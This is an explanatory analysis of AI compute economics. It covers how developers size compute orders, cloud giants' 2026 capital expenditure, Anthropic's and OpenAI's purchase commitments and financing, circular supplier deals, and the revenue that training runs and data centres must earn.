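Economists have a standard rule for how much stock to buy before demand is known, often explained with a newspaper seller deciding how many papers to buy each morning. Suppose a unit of compute costs a developer 1 and brings in 1.6 if customers use it. The developer then misses out on 0.6 of profit for each unit it is short and loses 1 for each unit that goes unused.

Let *p* be the probability that demand will be too low to use the next unit. Ordering that unit is worthwhile as long as the expected gain is greater than the expected waste:

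0.6 × (1 − *p*) > 1 × *p*

The two sides are equal when *p* is 0.6 / (0.6 + 1), or 0.375. In general, the developer should order up to this probability level:

(cost of being short) / (cost of being short + cost of excess)

If the developer thinks demand is equally likely to be anywhere between 50 and 150 units, it should order 87.5 units, which gives it a 37.5% chance of having enough. This order is below the average forecast of 100 because an idle unit costs more than a missed sale.

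Competition makes running short more expensive, because an insurer whose coding agents keep hitting usage limits may move to another developer and stay there. Suppose each missing unit also loses customers worth 1.4 in future profit. Each missing unit now costs the developer 2, so the level rises to 2 / (2 + 1), or 0.67. The order rises by a third, to about 117 units, although the developer's demand forecast has not changed.

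According to Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky*, a developer that runs short of compute can limit usage, delay new customers or buy scarcer compute that may cost more. In the third quarter of 2026 Anthropic bought more compute and took a $5 billion charge for capacity obtained at short notice, equal to about half of its compute and infrastructure bill for the quarter. A developer that can always find extra capacity has less reason to order early, because running short only means paying a higher price. But that capacity may not exist when every developer runs short at once.

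Spare compute can also have value, because a developer can use it for research or rent it out. If spare units recover half their cost, the cost of excess falls from 1 to 0.5, the level rises to 0.8 and the order rises to 130 units. The developer xAI, now part of SpaceX, rented an entire data centre, Colossus 1, to Anthropic.

Developers may not use this exact formula, and the 1.4 is only an illustration, but a developer that fears losing customers clearly has reason to order more chips. If its forecast proves too high, it can use the spare chips for training.

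### What the companies have ordered

The cloud giants' own guidance to investors puts their capital expenditure for 2026 at $720 billion to $740 billion. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, collected the figures:

| Capital expenditure planned for 2026 | In January | In October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
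| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | Over $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

The four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter, 84% more than a year earlier. Their October guidance is somewhat below Epoch AI's projection of $770 billion. Microsoft had lowered its figure by $5 billion since July, but it attributed the cut to late deliveries by outside suppliers, not weaker demand. Amazon told investors it expected to spend "meaningfully more in 2027", and Alphabet also expects a significant increase.

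Purchase commitments reach further into the future than capital expenditure, which covers assets a company is already buying. *Purchase Commitments, Explained* (Sean, 2026) notes that a commitment stays off the balance sheet until the supplier delivers, and that large buyers count their commitments in different ways. Alphabet reported $924 billion of future purchase commitments at the end of September 2026, more than four times its planned capital expenditure for the year. That sum includes energy and inventory as well as data centre equipment.

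According to EconoTimes, about $70.7 billion of Anthropic's $900.9 billion in purchase commitments and leases is due in the 12 months after September 2026, and $451.6 billion is due by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest is due between 2031 and 2045. The purchase commitments alone rose from $55 billion to about $314 billion in the nine months to September.

OpenAI's plans are similar in size but less well documented. The company told investors in February 2026 to expect about $600 billion of compute spending, and a July presentation raised the figure to $856 billion, according to Stan's *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (2026). Contracts are harder to change than plans, and AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft.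 This total includes each contract at its full stated value, even where that value is the maximum OpenAI could buy.

Adding all these sums together can count the same spending more than once. When Anthropic promises to pay Amazon for compute, Amazon may spend some of that money on a new data centre. The same project can then appear in Anthropic's commitments, Amazon's capital expenditure and a chipmaker's order book.

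### How much of it trains frontier models

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the frontier developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the frontier divisions of Google and Meta) used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. The rest served cloud customers, smaller developers and other kinds of AI, such as the systems that choose posts and advertisements on Instagram. OpenAI alone used about 10% to 15% of the world total.

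Even the frontier developers' share includes inference. In 2025, Anthropic put about 60% of its compute spending into research and training and the rest into serving customers. If the other developers divided their compute the same way, less than 30% of the world's AI compute went to frontier research and training. The true share could be quite different, because Google and Meta do not publish the split and final training runs are only one part of research.

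The frontier developers' share of the world's AI compute is probably growing. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold in 2025 while the world's total tripled. If OpenAI and Anthropic together started with 20% of the total, and their compute kept quadrupling each year while the total tripled, they would have about 40% after two and a half years and 80% within five. After that, their compute could grow only as fast as the industry could build it.

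Contracts for future compute are much more concentrated than present use. AIStockWire attributes 89% of the $1.57 trillion in contracts it lists to OpenAI and Anthropic. The list leaves out data centres that Google or Meta builds for its own use, so the two developers' share of all new capacity is lower. Still, a cloud company with contracts like these depends heavily on two customers.

### Where the money comes from

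For years the cloud giants could pay for data centres with cash from their other businesses, but that is becoming harder. Their combined free cash flow, the cash left after capital expenditure, fell from $209 billion to $62 billion in a year, according to Fitzgerald. Free cash flow was negative for Amazon, Alphabet and Meta in the third quarter.

Alphabet's operations brought in $42.3 billion in the third quarter, but it spent $51.4 billion on property and equipment. It more than covered the difference by selling $28.7 billion of bonds and $12.4 billion of new shares (Rijo, 2026, *Alphabet's free cash flow drops to negative $9.1bn despite $26.2bn profit*).

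Alphabet could report a profit in the same quarter because companies spread the cost of an asset over its useful life. A $60 million set of servers expected to last six years reduces profit by $10 million a year, although the company pays the full amount at the start. Alphabet recorded only $8.4 billion of such costs in the quarter, but today's purchases will reduce its profits for years, whether or not customers use the servers.

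Bonds now pay for a large part of the expansion. EconoTimes' *Bank of England Estimates Potential Hyperscaler Exposure* (2026) includes an estimate that large cloud companies and similar firms will issue more than $305 billion in bonds in 2026, about 8% of all bonds from companies with good credit ratings.

Leases let a developer obtain compute without buying the chips or the building. Anthropic spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026 but had signed about $321.4 billion of leases that had not yet started, according to Global Data Center Hub's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (2026). The owner of a planned data centre can show Anthropic's signed lease to a bank and borrow against the expected rent. The owner then owes the debt but depends on Anthropic's rent to repay it.

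Suppliers also provide finance. Forlini (2026), in *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, lists up to $42 billion for Anthropic from the chip designer Broadcom, $20 billion from Google and $15 billion from Amazon. In November, Oracle said that its contract with OpenAI was fully funded after it raised $20 billion (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). This presumably means that Oracle has the money to build the capacity, but it doesn't show that OpenAI can pay for it over the life of the contract.

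### When suppliers invest in their customers

Suppose a chipmaker invests $10 billion in a developer, which then spends it on the chipmaker's products. The chipmaker reports $10 billion of sales, although no money has come from anyone else. Investors call this a circular deal. In *Global Financial Markets Face Rising Risks From AI, Bond Yields, and Cyberattacks*, a blog post for the International Monetary Fund (IMF), Vamvakidis and Wu (2026) counted 14 such deals since 2023. Together, the deals involved about $300 billion of share purchases, $650 billion of debt and $1.4 trillion of promised future revenue.

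Whether a circular deal overstates demand depends on how much customers later pay the developer. If insurers and other customers pay $17 billion for what the chips produce, the order was justified, and the chipmaker's investment only brought it forward. If they pay $2 billion, the $10 billion of sales overstated demand, and the chipmaker has exchanged its chips for shares in a struggling company. The chipmaker's accounts would look the same in both cases on the day of the deal.

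The best test is whether customers outside the circle pay more than the compute costs. Anthropic passes for now, since its compute and infrastructure costs were only about 58% of its third-quarter revenue. The suppliers' $26.0 billion investment in November would cover its compute commitments for only four or five months. But some of its customers are less independent than they seem. Amazon, Google and Microsoft buy Anthropic's models, but they also sell it compute and own its shares, and many of the heaviest spenders in Ramp's data are startups that depend on investors.

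OpenAI's position is weaker. According to Epoch AI, its president, Greg Brockman, testified that it would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Its likely revenue is about $39 billion, so investors have to pay for some of the compute, and orders funded by investors are weaker evidence of customer demand. The spending may still turn out well, since Anthropic's compute costs were twice its revenue in early 2025.

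Neither result reveals much about contracts that run into the 2030s. Customers' payments in 2026 can justify the chips now in use, but cannot show that there will be enough demand for data centres not yet built.

### Who must still pay if demand falls short

An insurer that pays for AI by usage can cut its bill within weeks, but the AI's developer may be unable to cut its own bill as quickly. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic has promised Google a minimum of $121.3 billion, Amazon $110.0 billion and Microsoft $44.9 billion, under contracts that end between 2033 and 2036. If Anthropic spends less than the minimum with Google or Amazon, it must pay the difference. It can cancel undelivered parts of the Microsoft contract, but it can leave the Amazon contract only if Amazon commits a serious breach and fails to correct it.

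Other commitments are much less binding. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, but either side can end the deal with 90 days' notice, according to PitchBook (2026). The contract is worth about $45 billion over three years, yet Anthropic would owe less than $4 billion after giving notice. Leaving quickly could cost it another $3 billion to $5 billion in duplicate capacity and other disruption. AIStockWire found no published cancellation terms for most of OpenAI's contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the $730.4 billion OpenAI would have to pay if it cancelled.

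Suppose Anthropic's revenue fell by half, to about $40 billion a year. Its commitments average about $106 billion a year until the end of 2030, which would leave a gap of about $66 billion a year before staff costs. Anthropic had $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised about $117.6 billion more in November, which together would cover the gap for less than four years. Only $70.7 billion is due in the first year, so the gap would be smaller at first and larger later.

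Anthropic's shareholders would bear the first losses. OpenAI has less room for error because its plan already involves spending $278 billion more cash than it brings in, so it would need investors to keep funding it after a disappointment.

If an AI developer could no longer pay, its suppliers would bear the loss, even if their contracts forbid cancellation. The AI developers' largest commitments equal 9.9 times Oracle's annual revenue and 3,133 times that of the data centre company Nscale, according to Cape Fear Advisors' *Adding It Up* (2026). Amazon or Microsoft could survive the loss of a large customer far more easily than a supplier that depends mainly on one.

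The supplier's lenders would be next to bear losses. They could take over the data centre and look for another tenant, but rents would be low if several developers had cut back at once. Chipmakers would keep the money for chips they had already delivered but lose future orders. Other users of AI might gain, because the owners of surplus chips would probably rent them out cheaply.

Share prices can fall long before anyone misses a payment. On October 8, 2026, the day the Financial Times published its $50 billion figure for OpenAI, shares in CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, fell 8%, Oracle's fell 6% and Nvidia's fell 3%. Cape Fear Advisors cautions that this timing does not prove the report caused the falls. The Financial Times said its figure was lower than the earlier $70 billion because investors had adjusted OpenAI's figure to match Anthropic's way of counting cloud sales. If so, the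 shares fell after a change in how sales were counted, without any loss of customers.

### What the IMF and the Bank of England warned of

In October 2026, Vamvakidis and Wu warned that disappointing AI profits could set off a fall in share prices, and that circular deals could make the fall worse. A chipmaker that invested in a developer and also lent it money could lose on the shares, the loan and future sales at once, a danger Wu called a "triple whammy" (Stan, 2026, *IMF says $1.4tn in circular AI deals could deepen a market correction*). An ordinary supplier would lose only the sales.

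The Bank of England said in November that AI investment was supporting global growth but that the scale and breadth of its financing made the financial system more vulnerable to setbacks, as Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026) reports. The Bank estimated the cloud giants' potential exposure at just over $4 trillion. EconoTimes reports that this includes existing debt, leases, purchase commitments, guarantees and backup loans.

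The $4 trillion figure is more useful as a measure of how many lenders and suppliers depend on the same forecast. It is not a prediction of losses, because most of the cloud giants' promises would still be worth something in a downturn and these companies have large businesses outside AI. Insurers and pension funds are major buyers of corporate bonds, so an insurer that cut its AI spending may still have helped pay for the data centres through its own investments.

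### What companies would cut first

Companies that needed to cut back would probably start with deals they had not yet signed. They would then drop contracts with short notice periods, such as Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, and capacity that suppliers had failed to deliver on time. A cloud company could also finish a building but delay filling it with chips. That could save a lot of money, since servers and networking equipment made up about 65% of Alphabet's spending on technical infrastructure in the third quarter, and they need replacing much sooner than buildings.

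If customer demand falls, training runs on existing chips might be among the last things developers cut. A developer that must pay for compute whether or not it uses it saves little money by cancelling a training run, and lower demand would leave more chips free for research. But if the developer can rent the compute to someone else, using it for training means giving up that rent.

The effect on frontier models would therefore be delayed. If developers sharply reduced their orders in early 2027, they would still receive most of the capacity they had booked for that year, and the shortage of new compute for training would begin in 2028.

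## How much revenue a training budget must earn

A developer can train new models on chips it has already booked even if sales disappoint for a year or two. Over a longer period, customers have to cover the cost or investors lose money. The revenue required depends on whether that cost means one training run, a year's training budget or the data centres.

### A run, a budget and a building

Developers rarely publish the cost of a training run. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed in 2024 that a run then cost around $1 billion and that one in 2026 might cost more than $10 billion, according to the Marketing AI Institute. He later told the Council on Foreign Relations that the industry was getting to $10 billion. Anthropic may not have spent that much on one run. Its compute and infrastructure cost about $19 billion in the first nine months of 2026. If research and training took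 60% of that, as in 2025, a $10 billion run would have used almost nine tenths of the research and training share.

A training budget also pays for experiments, failed runs and researchers' salaries. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated that OpenAI spent $15 billion on research and development in 2025. Epoch AI puts the company's total compute budget for 2026 at about $50 billion, roughly triple the year before. Research and training seem to have taken about half of OpenAI's compute spending in 2025. At the same share, they would take about $24 billion in 2026, not counting salaries.

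A data centre costs more still, but its owner pays at the start and uses it for years. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the typical cost of building and equipping a one-gigawatt AI data centre at $38 billion, plus $0.9 billion a year to run it. To recover these costs over six years with a 10% return, the owner would have to charge about $11 billion a year. Anthropic's compute and infrastructure cost almost $10 billion between July and September 2026, equivalent to renting three or four such data centres at that price. The developer's training and inference costs already include this rent, so adding the price of the data centre would count the same chips twice.

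### The break-even rule

Gross margin is the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers. If an insurer pays $100 for tokens that cost $50 to produce, the margin is 50%, and $50 is left to pay for training. A model has paid for itself when:

revenue over the model's life = training cost / gross margin

At a 50% margin, a model that cost $10 billion to train must earn $20 billion in revenue to recover that cost. If a better model replaces it after a year, the required revenue is $20 billion a year. If the replacement comes after six months, the required rate doubles to $40 billion a year. At a 30% margin and a six-month life, it is about $67 billion a year.

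A 50% margin is plausible for Anthropic. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) implies that the company's entire compute bill, including research, was 55% of its revenue in the first half of 2026. If research compute had stayed at its 2025 level of roughly $2 billion per half-year, inference would have cost 42% of revenue, leaving a margin of 58%. Research compute has probably grown, which would raise the margin, but the cloud companies' share of sales would lower it.

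Sevilla and colleagues applied this kind of sum to GPT-5, OpenAI's main model from August to December 2025. OpenAI does not report revenue by model, so they counted everything the company sold in those four months. Revenue was about $6 billion and inference cost about $4 billion, which left a gross profit of around $2 billion and a margin of about 30%. OpenAI had spent about $5 billion on research and development in the four months before the release. To cover that spending at the same margin, GPT-5 needed about $17 billion in revenue, nearly three times the actual figure. That would have taken ten or eleven months at the same pace, but OpenAI replaced the model after four, under pressure from Google's Gemini 3 Pro.

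The size of the loss depends on which research costs are charged to GPT-5. Including earlier work on models that reason before answering would increase the loss. Some of the $5 billion also helped OpenAI build later models, and charging that part to those models would reduce GPT-5's loss.

Free users also lower OpenAI's margin. Sevilla and colleagues cite reports that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2025 on inference for paying users, out of more than $8 billion in total inference spending. Revenue that year was about $13.1 billion, so the margin on paying users was around 65%. An insurer's payments therefore contributed about twice as much to OpenAI's other costs, including research, as one would estimate from the overall margin.

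### Two ways to keep the accounts

Amodei argues that yearly accounts give a misleading picture of AI developers. In one example, a developer trains a model in 2023 for $100 million. The model earns $200 million in 2024, but that year the developer also spends $1 billion training its successor. The developer therefore loses $800 million in 2024, even though the first model earned twice what it cost to train. Dubach's *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls* quotes this example from the Cheeky Pint podcast episode *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei on designing AGI-pilled products, model economics*.

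The table continues the example for two more years. Each model still earns twice its cost, but the cost of training stops growing after 2025.

| Year | Earned by the previous model | Spent on the next model | Company's result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | Nothing | $0.1 billion | −$0.1 billion |
| 2024 | $0.2 billion | $1 billion | −$0.8 billion |
| 2025 | $2 billion | $10 billion | −$8 billion |
| 2026 | $20 billion | $10 billion | +$10 billion |

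The company loses money as long as each new model costs more than the last one returns. Here every model returns twice its cost, so a tenfold increase in training costs produces a large loss, while a less than twofold increase would produce a profit. A growing company can accept such losses for years if its models pay for themselves.

The example leaves out the cost of serving customers. At a 50% margin, $200 million of revenue leaves $100 million, so the first model would only break even. The example also counts only the cost of each model's own training run, although the company has to pay for failed experiments and staff as well. The newsletter Where's Your Ed At, which is sceptical of AI finance, calculates that OpenAI would have lost $2.2 billion in 2024 even with no training costs. Sevilla and colleagues calculate that OpenAI would have about broken even that year without research and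 development or payment in shares. The two calculations probably exclude different costs.

A bigger problem is that accounts for each model are always out of date. They show a profit on models that customers have already paid for, but not whether the newest model, which costs far more, will make one. In the table, the first two models make a combined profit of $1.1 billion. If the third costs $10 billion and earns only $8.9 billion, its loss cancels that profit. Dubach says a twofold return may not hold at this scale and rivals may catch up within six months.

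If the company in the example stopped training when costs got too high, it could keep the last model's revenue and make a large profit, but only for as long as customers stayed. An open-weight model that matched that model a year later would force the company to lower its price. Spending ten times as much on every new model is a sound investment if each one brings in ten times the revenue. But if a developer must spend that much just to keep its existing customers, the spending is a cost of staying in business, and leaving it out of the accounts hides a loss.

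Anthropic's results so far fit Amodei's reasoning. *Anthropic's leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's operating loss grew from $2.98 billion in 2024 to $8.06 billion in 2025, on revenue of $4.6 billion. In the second quarter of 2026, it made an operating profit of $974 million. Its $567 million loss in the third quarter included $2 billion of non-cash charges for matching employees' donations, Nolan reports, so it would otherwise have made a profit. Anthropic's finances improved while its compute spending was growing about fourfold a year because its revenue grew even faster.

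OpenAI is still far from that point. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company's operating loss in the third quarter was about $13.5 billion on revenue of $10 billion. The loss may prove to be a good investment if a model that OpenAI is training now brings in several times today's revenue, but a company whose next model was going to fail could report the same loss.

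### Paying for the data centres

The four cloud giants plan about $730 billion of capital expenditure for 2026. Spread over six years, that is about $122 billion a year. Investors who want a 10% return on the $730 billion need another $73 billion a year, so the assets have to earn about $195 billion a year after other costs. If those costs, such as electricity, staff and sales, take half of revenue, revenue has to be about $390 billion a year.

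The required revenue changes a great deal with the life of the assets and the share of revenue left to pay for them:

| Life of the assets | 30% of revenue left | 50% left | 70% left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | $1,054 billion | $633 billion | $452 billion |
| 4 years | $852 billion | $511 billion | $365 billion |
| 6 years | $649 billion | $389 billion | $278 billion |

These figures are somewhat too high because they include a 10% return on the full $730 billion every year, even after investors have recovered some of their money. If customers paid off the $730 billion like a mortgage, in equal yearly amounts, the $390 billion would fall to about $335 billion.

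Chip life is uncertain because a chip can stop being worth running long before it breaks. If new chips produce tokens for a third of the cost, the owner of old ones has to cut prices to keep them in use. Buildings last much longer than chips. Suppose servers and networking equipment make up 65% of the spending, as they did at Alphabet in the third quarter, and last four years, while everything else lasts twenty. The required revenue is then about $410 billion, so an average life of six years is reasonable even if the chips last only four.

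OpenAI and Anthropic together had run-rate revenue of about $121 billion at the end of September, less than a third of the $390 billion the four cloud giants need to earn. Much of the cloud giants' compute serves other purposes, so they do not need to earn the whole sum from these two companies. But the $390 billion covers only the assets bought in 2026. If the cloud giants spent $730 billion every year and equipment lasted six years, they would eventually be paying for six years of purchases at once. Just replacing worn-out equipment would then take $1.46 trillion of revenue a year at a 50% margin, before any return to investors.

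### Published estimates

The best-known estimate comes from David Cahn of the venture capital firm Sequoia, who calculated in 2024 that AI would need to bring in $600 billion of revenue a year. He started with Nvidia's expected sales of about $150 billion a year and doubled them to include buildings, energy and other data centre costs. He then doubled the result to allow for a 50% margin for the companies that use the chips.

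Cahn's $600 billion is the revenue that one year's spending must bring in over the life of what it buys, before any return to investors. Spread over six years, that is $100 billion a year. If the industry keeps spending at the same rate, it will need $600 billion every year, and since 2024 it has spent much more each year. Cahn also warned that without a monopoly or oligopoly, competition tends to push prices down to the cost of producing one more unit, as in air travel. Airlines' net margin averaged 0.8% between 1945 and 2000, according to Dubach's *AI Models Are the New Rebar*.

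Bain estimated in September 2025 that the industry would need $2 trillion of revenue a year by 2030 and would probably fall $800 billion short. It assumed capital expenditure of $500 billion a year and the usual ratio at cloud companies, about $4 of revenue for every $1 of capital expenditure. The four cloud giants passed $500 billion in 2026, four years early. At the same ratio, capital expenditure of $730 billion would require about $2.9 trillion of revenue, although a company can spend more relative to its revenue for a while if it borrows.

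JPMorgan's figure is much lower. In November 2025 its analysts wrote that a 10% return on AI investment through 2030 would require about $650 billion a year in revenue "into perpetuity", according to Tom's Hardware. *How is AI being monetized?* (Aliaga, 2026), a JPMorgan article, compares this to $35 a month from every iPhone user. A 10% return on the roughly $5 trillion investment is $500 billion a year. The other $150 billion would have to cover all running costs and replace worn-out equipment, but replacing a sixth of the $5 trillion every year would cost over $800 billion. The estimate therefore seems to be a minimum, and a low one if chips need replacing every few years.

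JPMorgan has since raised its estimate of the investment to $5.5 trillion, including $4.1 trillion of debt, according to Fortune (June 2026). If the required revenue has risen in proportion, it is now about $700 billion a year. The bank's greatest fear was a repeat of the telecoms boom, when companies laid fibre-optic cable faster than their revenue grew to pay for it.

PitchBook estimated in 2026 that Anthropic would need a gross margin of 40% to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030 to be worth $965 billion, its valuation in May. It calculated that with a margin below 35%, the company's fair value would fall by at least 70%. Anthropic's shares were worth about $1.4 trillion in early December. At the same ratio of value to revenue, the company would need revenue of $500 billion to $650 billion in 2030 to justify that price, or six to eight times its revenue run-rate in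 October.

### What developers expect to spend and earn

OpenAI's and Anthropic's own forecasts mostly become public through leaks. In April 2026 the Wall Street Journal published internal projections from both companies, which SaaStr (2026) summarised. OpenAI expected to spend $121 billion on compute in 2028, lose $85 billion that year and break even after 2030. Anthropic expected its training costs to peak at around $30 billion and to make a profit in 2028 or 2029. OpenAI's $121 billion may include compute for serving customers, so the difference in training costs may be smaller than it looks.

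At a 50% margin, $60 billion of revenue a year would cover Anthropic's $30 billion, and its run-rate passed that level in the summer. But its costs have also grown faster than it expected. At the third-quarter rate, it spends close to $40 billion a year on compute and infrastructure. If research and training still take 60% of that, they already cost about $24 billion a year, close to a peak that Anthropic had projected for about 2028.

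OpenAI's July presentation forecast $350 billion of revenue in 2030. If revenue were $35 billion in 2026 and $105 billion in 2027, then grew steadily to $350 billion, it would total about $880 billion over five years. The presentation put compute and infrastructure costs at $856 billion over the same period, which would use up nearly all of that revenue and leave investors or lenders to cover most other costs.

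The presentation also lowered OpenAI's projected cash shortfall for 2026 to 2030 from about $305 billion to $278 billion, although planned compute spending was well above the company's February target. Stan explains that partners finance much of the construction. What they spend upfront does not count toward OpenAI's shortfall, but they will expect to recover it from OpenAI later.

These projections change quickly. OpenAI now expects to use $45 billion of cash in 2026, roughly 80% more than it had forecast, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026). It expects to use another $40 billion in 2027 even if revenue triples. Its forecast for 2026 was wrong by $20 billion within the same year, so its forecasts are weak evidence about 2030.

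### When expected automation justifies more

All these sums are small compared with what employers pay for labor. Suppose there is a 10% chance that by 2031 AI does work that now costs employers $30 trillion a year, and that AI suppliers receive a tenth of that as revenue. They would take in $3 trillion a year and, at a 50% margin, keep $1.5 trillion after the cost of serving customers. Allowing for the 90% chance that this doesn't happen, the expected gain is $150 billion a year. An investor who wants a 10% annual return should be willing to pay $1.5 trillion for that income once it begins, which is equivalent to about $930 billion today. That is more than the largest cloud companies plan to spend in 2026, even though the investment would probably fail.

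Many leaders at AI companies think the chance is far higher than 10%. Sevilla and colleagues note that on this view, revenue could far exceed development costs even with thin margins and short-lived models. But they acknowledge that research costs might grow as fast as revenue.

The justified spending depends heavily on the supplier's share. If competition leaves suppliers with 1% of the wages instead of 10%, it falls from $930 billion to $93 billion. Estimates of AI's total value often leave out this share. Fortune (2025) reports that Goldman Sachs valued the income that American owners of capital would gain from AI at $8 trillion, with a range of $5 trillion to $19 trillion, and concluded that the amount of AI investment was no cause for concern. But those owners include the shareholders of companies that use AI, such as insurers, as well as those of its suppliers. If suppliers got a tenth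 of the $8 trillion, they would receive $800 billion, barely more than the cloud giants plan to spend in 2026. Goldman also pointed out that AI investment was below 1% of American output, compared with 2% to 5% in earlier technology booms. The cloud giants' planned spending for 2026 is a little over 2%, though not all of it is for AI or in the United States.

If automation arrives in 2036 instead of 2031, the justified spending falls from $930 billion to about $580 billion. Most chips bought in 2026 will also be obsolete by 2031, so an investor could wait and buy better ones. Large purchases now make sense only if today's training brings automation closer or secures the developer a place in the later market. Spending also has practical limits. Epoch AI observes that AI capital expenditure is already approaching $1 trillion a year, and that increasing compute much faster would require dramatic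 changes in the economy.

Amodei expects very powerful AI soon but is cautious for similar reasons. Fortune (2026) reports that in February 2026 he thought AI equal to "a country of geniuses" might exist within one to two years, but that trillions of dollars in revenue could take another one to five years to follow. He warned that buying data centres too quickly could be "ruinous" if the forecast was even slightly wrong. Suppose a developer with $80 billion of revenue expects tenfold growth and commits to $400 billion a year of compute. If revenue instead grows fourfold, to $320 billion, the developer will be unable to pay for its compute despite very rapid growth.

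## Whether corporate demand or something else sets training budgets

Amodei's warning about buying data centres too early assumes that customers will have to pay for them, but some developers have other sources of money. If every firm stopped paying for AI services in January 2027, while consumers, advertisers and investors carried on as before, only some training budgets would survive.

### Developers without their business customers

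Anthropic would suffer most, because businesses supply at least four fifths of its revenue. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* notes that the company is not building an advertising network, and quotes an analyst who calls Claude "just not competitive as a consumer AI platform". Anthropic had $131.9 billion at the end of September and raised about $117.6 billion in November from the public and its suppliers. That total of roughly $250 billion would last a little over two years if Anthropic had to meet all its compute commitments and its other costs stayed at their third-quarter level. It would then need new investors, who would have lost their main reason to invest.

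OpenAI relies more on consumers. InterCapital, an investor blog, described OpenAI's revenue in mid-2026 as consumer-dominated, though the company's enterprise business has grown quickly since. Customers of all kinds covered only about 43% of OpenAI's costs in the third quarter. If half of its revenue came from businesses (an assumption, since OpenAI does not publish the split), losing that half would raise the share of costs that investors must cover from 57% to as much as 79%. OpenAI's training budget therefore depends at least as much on what investors expect as on what firms now pay.

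Google could keep training without any business customers for AI. Alphabet earns much of its cash from advertising, and in the third quarter its operations generated more than four times as much cash as Anthropic spent on compute. Google's data centre construction is harder to pay for from that cash, and Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported a plan to raise $80 billion for it. Epoch AI notes that about half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud division, which serves outside customers and sells the Gemini models to firms. If those customers left, Google would have less reason to build data centres but more idle chips, so its training might speed up for a year or two.

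Meta's revenue also comes overwhelmingly from advertising. Most advertisers are businesses, but they are buying attention, not AI services. According to outside estimates cited by Epoch AI, about half of Meta's chips ran the systems that choose posts and advertisements in mid-2025. Late that year Meta shifted sharply towards frontier models and offered researchers very high pay. It is the clearest case of a company that can pay for frontier training despite having almost no business customers for AI, as long as its shareholders allow it.

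The developer xAI built its data centres with little business revenue, and its parent SpaceX raised $75 billion when it went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Corporate demand still affected who used xAI's chips. By the time SpaceX went public, xAI had agreed to rent the Colossus 1 data centre, which held nearly half of its compute, to Anthropic, which had the business customers, in a deal worth up to $15 billion a year. Forlini reports that further deals, the last of them in October, raised the possible total to $120.5 billion through 2029. SpaceX is meanwhile expanding a second data centre for its own models, so part of what businesses pay Anthropic may now help train a competing model.

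A laboratory can also raise money without a product. Safe Superintelligence, which the former OpenAI chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded in 2024, raised $1 billion within three months of its founding and said it would sell nothing until it had built a superintelligent system. OpenAI did most of the work on GPT-4 before it released ChatGPT, when its yearly revenue was about $28 million. At Anthropic's present rate of spending, however, $1 billion pays for nine days of compute. Investors' money was enough to reach the frontier in 2022, but a laboratory without revenue would now need far more of it.

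The table compares the five largest developers. It gives compute in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The compute estimates come from Epoch AI's work above and its comparison of chip users.

| Developer | Compute at end of 2025 | Main sources of money | Training budget without business customers |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.7 million | Investors, consumers, businesses | Smaller, unless investors paid more |
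| Google | 1 to 2.5 million | Advertising, cloud services | Secure |
| Anthropic | Over 1 million | Businesses, investors | Safe for about two years |
| Meta | Under 2.3 million | Advertising | Almost unchanged |
| xAI | 0.6 to 0.7 million | SpaceX and its investors, rent from Anthropic | Smaller if Anthropic stopped paying rent |

A more realistic case is a lasting 10% fall in business revenue. Suppose this cut the training budget by 8% at Anthropic, 4% at OpenAI and 1% at each of the others. Weighted by compute at the end of 2025, the average cut would be about 3%. These percentages are guesses, but the average would stay well below 10% unless Google and Meta depended on AI customers far more than their accounts suggest. The average cut is probably rising, because Anthropic's compute spending has grown about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to Epoch AI's *Leading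 AI companies*.

### Reasons to spend that do not depend on today's customers

Cheap capital lets developers spend before customers pay. In November 2025, when its run-rate revenue was below $9 billion, Anthropic announced a $50 billion plan for American data centres. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt tied to the plan and found that lenders had arranged much of it before Anthropic's revenue rose sharply in 2026. Anthropic's revenue at the time cannot explain those loans. Cheap capital explains their timing better than the lenders' reasons for making them, because the lenders expected Anthropic, or another tenant, to pay rent for years, and a developer can pay rent only out of sales or new investment.

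Belief in far more capable AI also overlaps with corporate demand. An investor who expects AI to do $30 trillion of work a year expects employers to pay for it, which is corporate demand for a product that does not exist yet. If insurers stopped buying today's AI because it kept misreading claims, that investor would have reason to doubt the larger forecast, but if they stopped because a regulator had banned automated claims decisions, the forecast for other industries might hardly change.

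Some founders and researchers would want to build frontier models even if nobody paid for them. Their wishes can determine how a company spends its money, but when spending reaches tens of billions of dollars a year, the money has to come from someone else.

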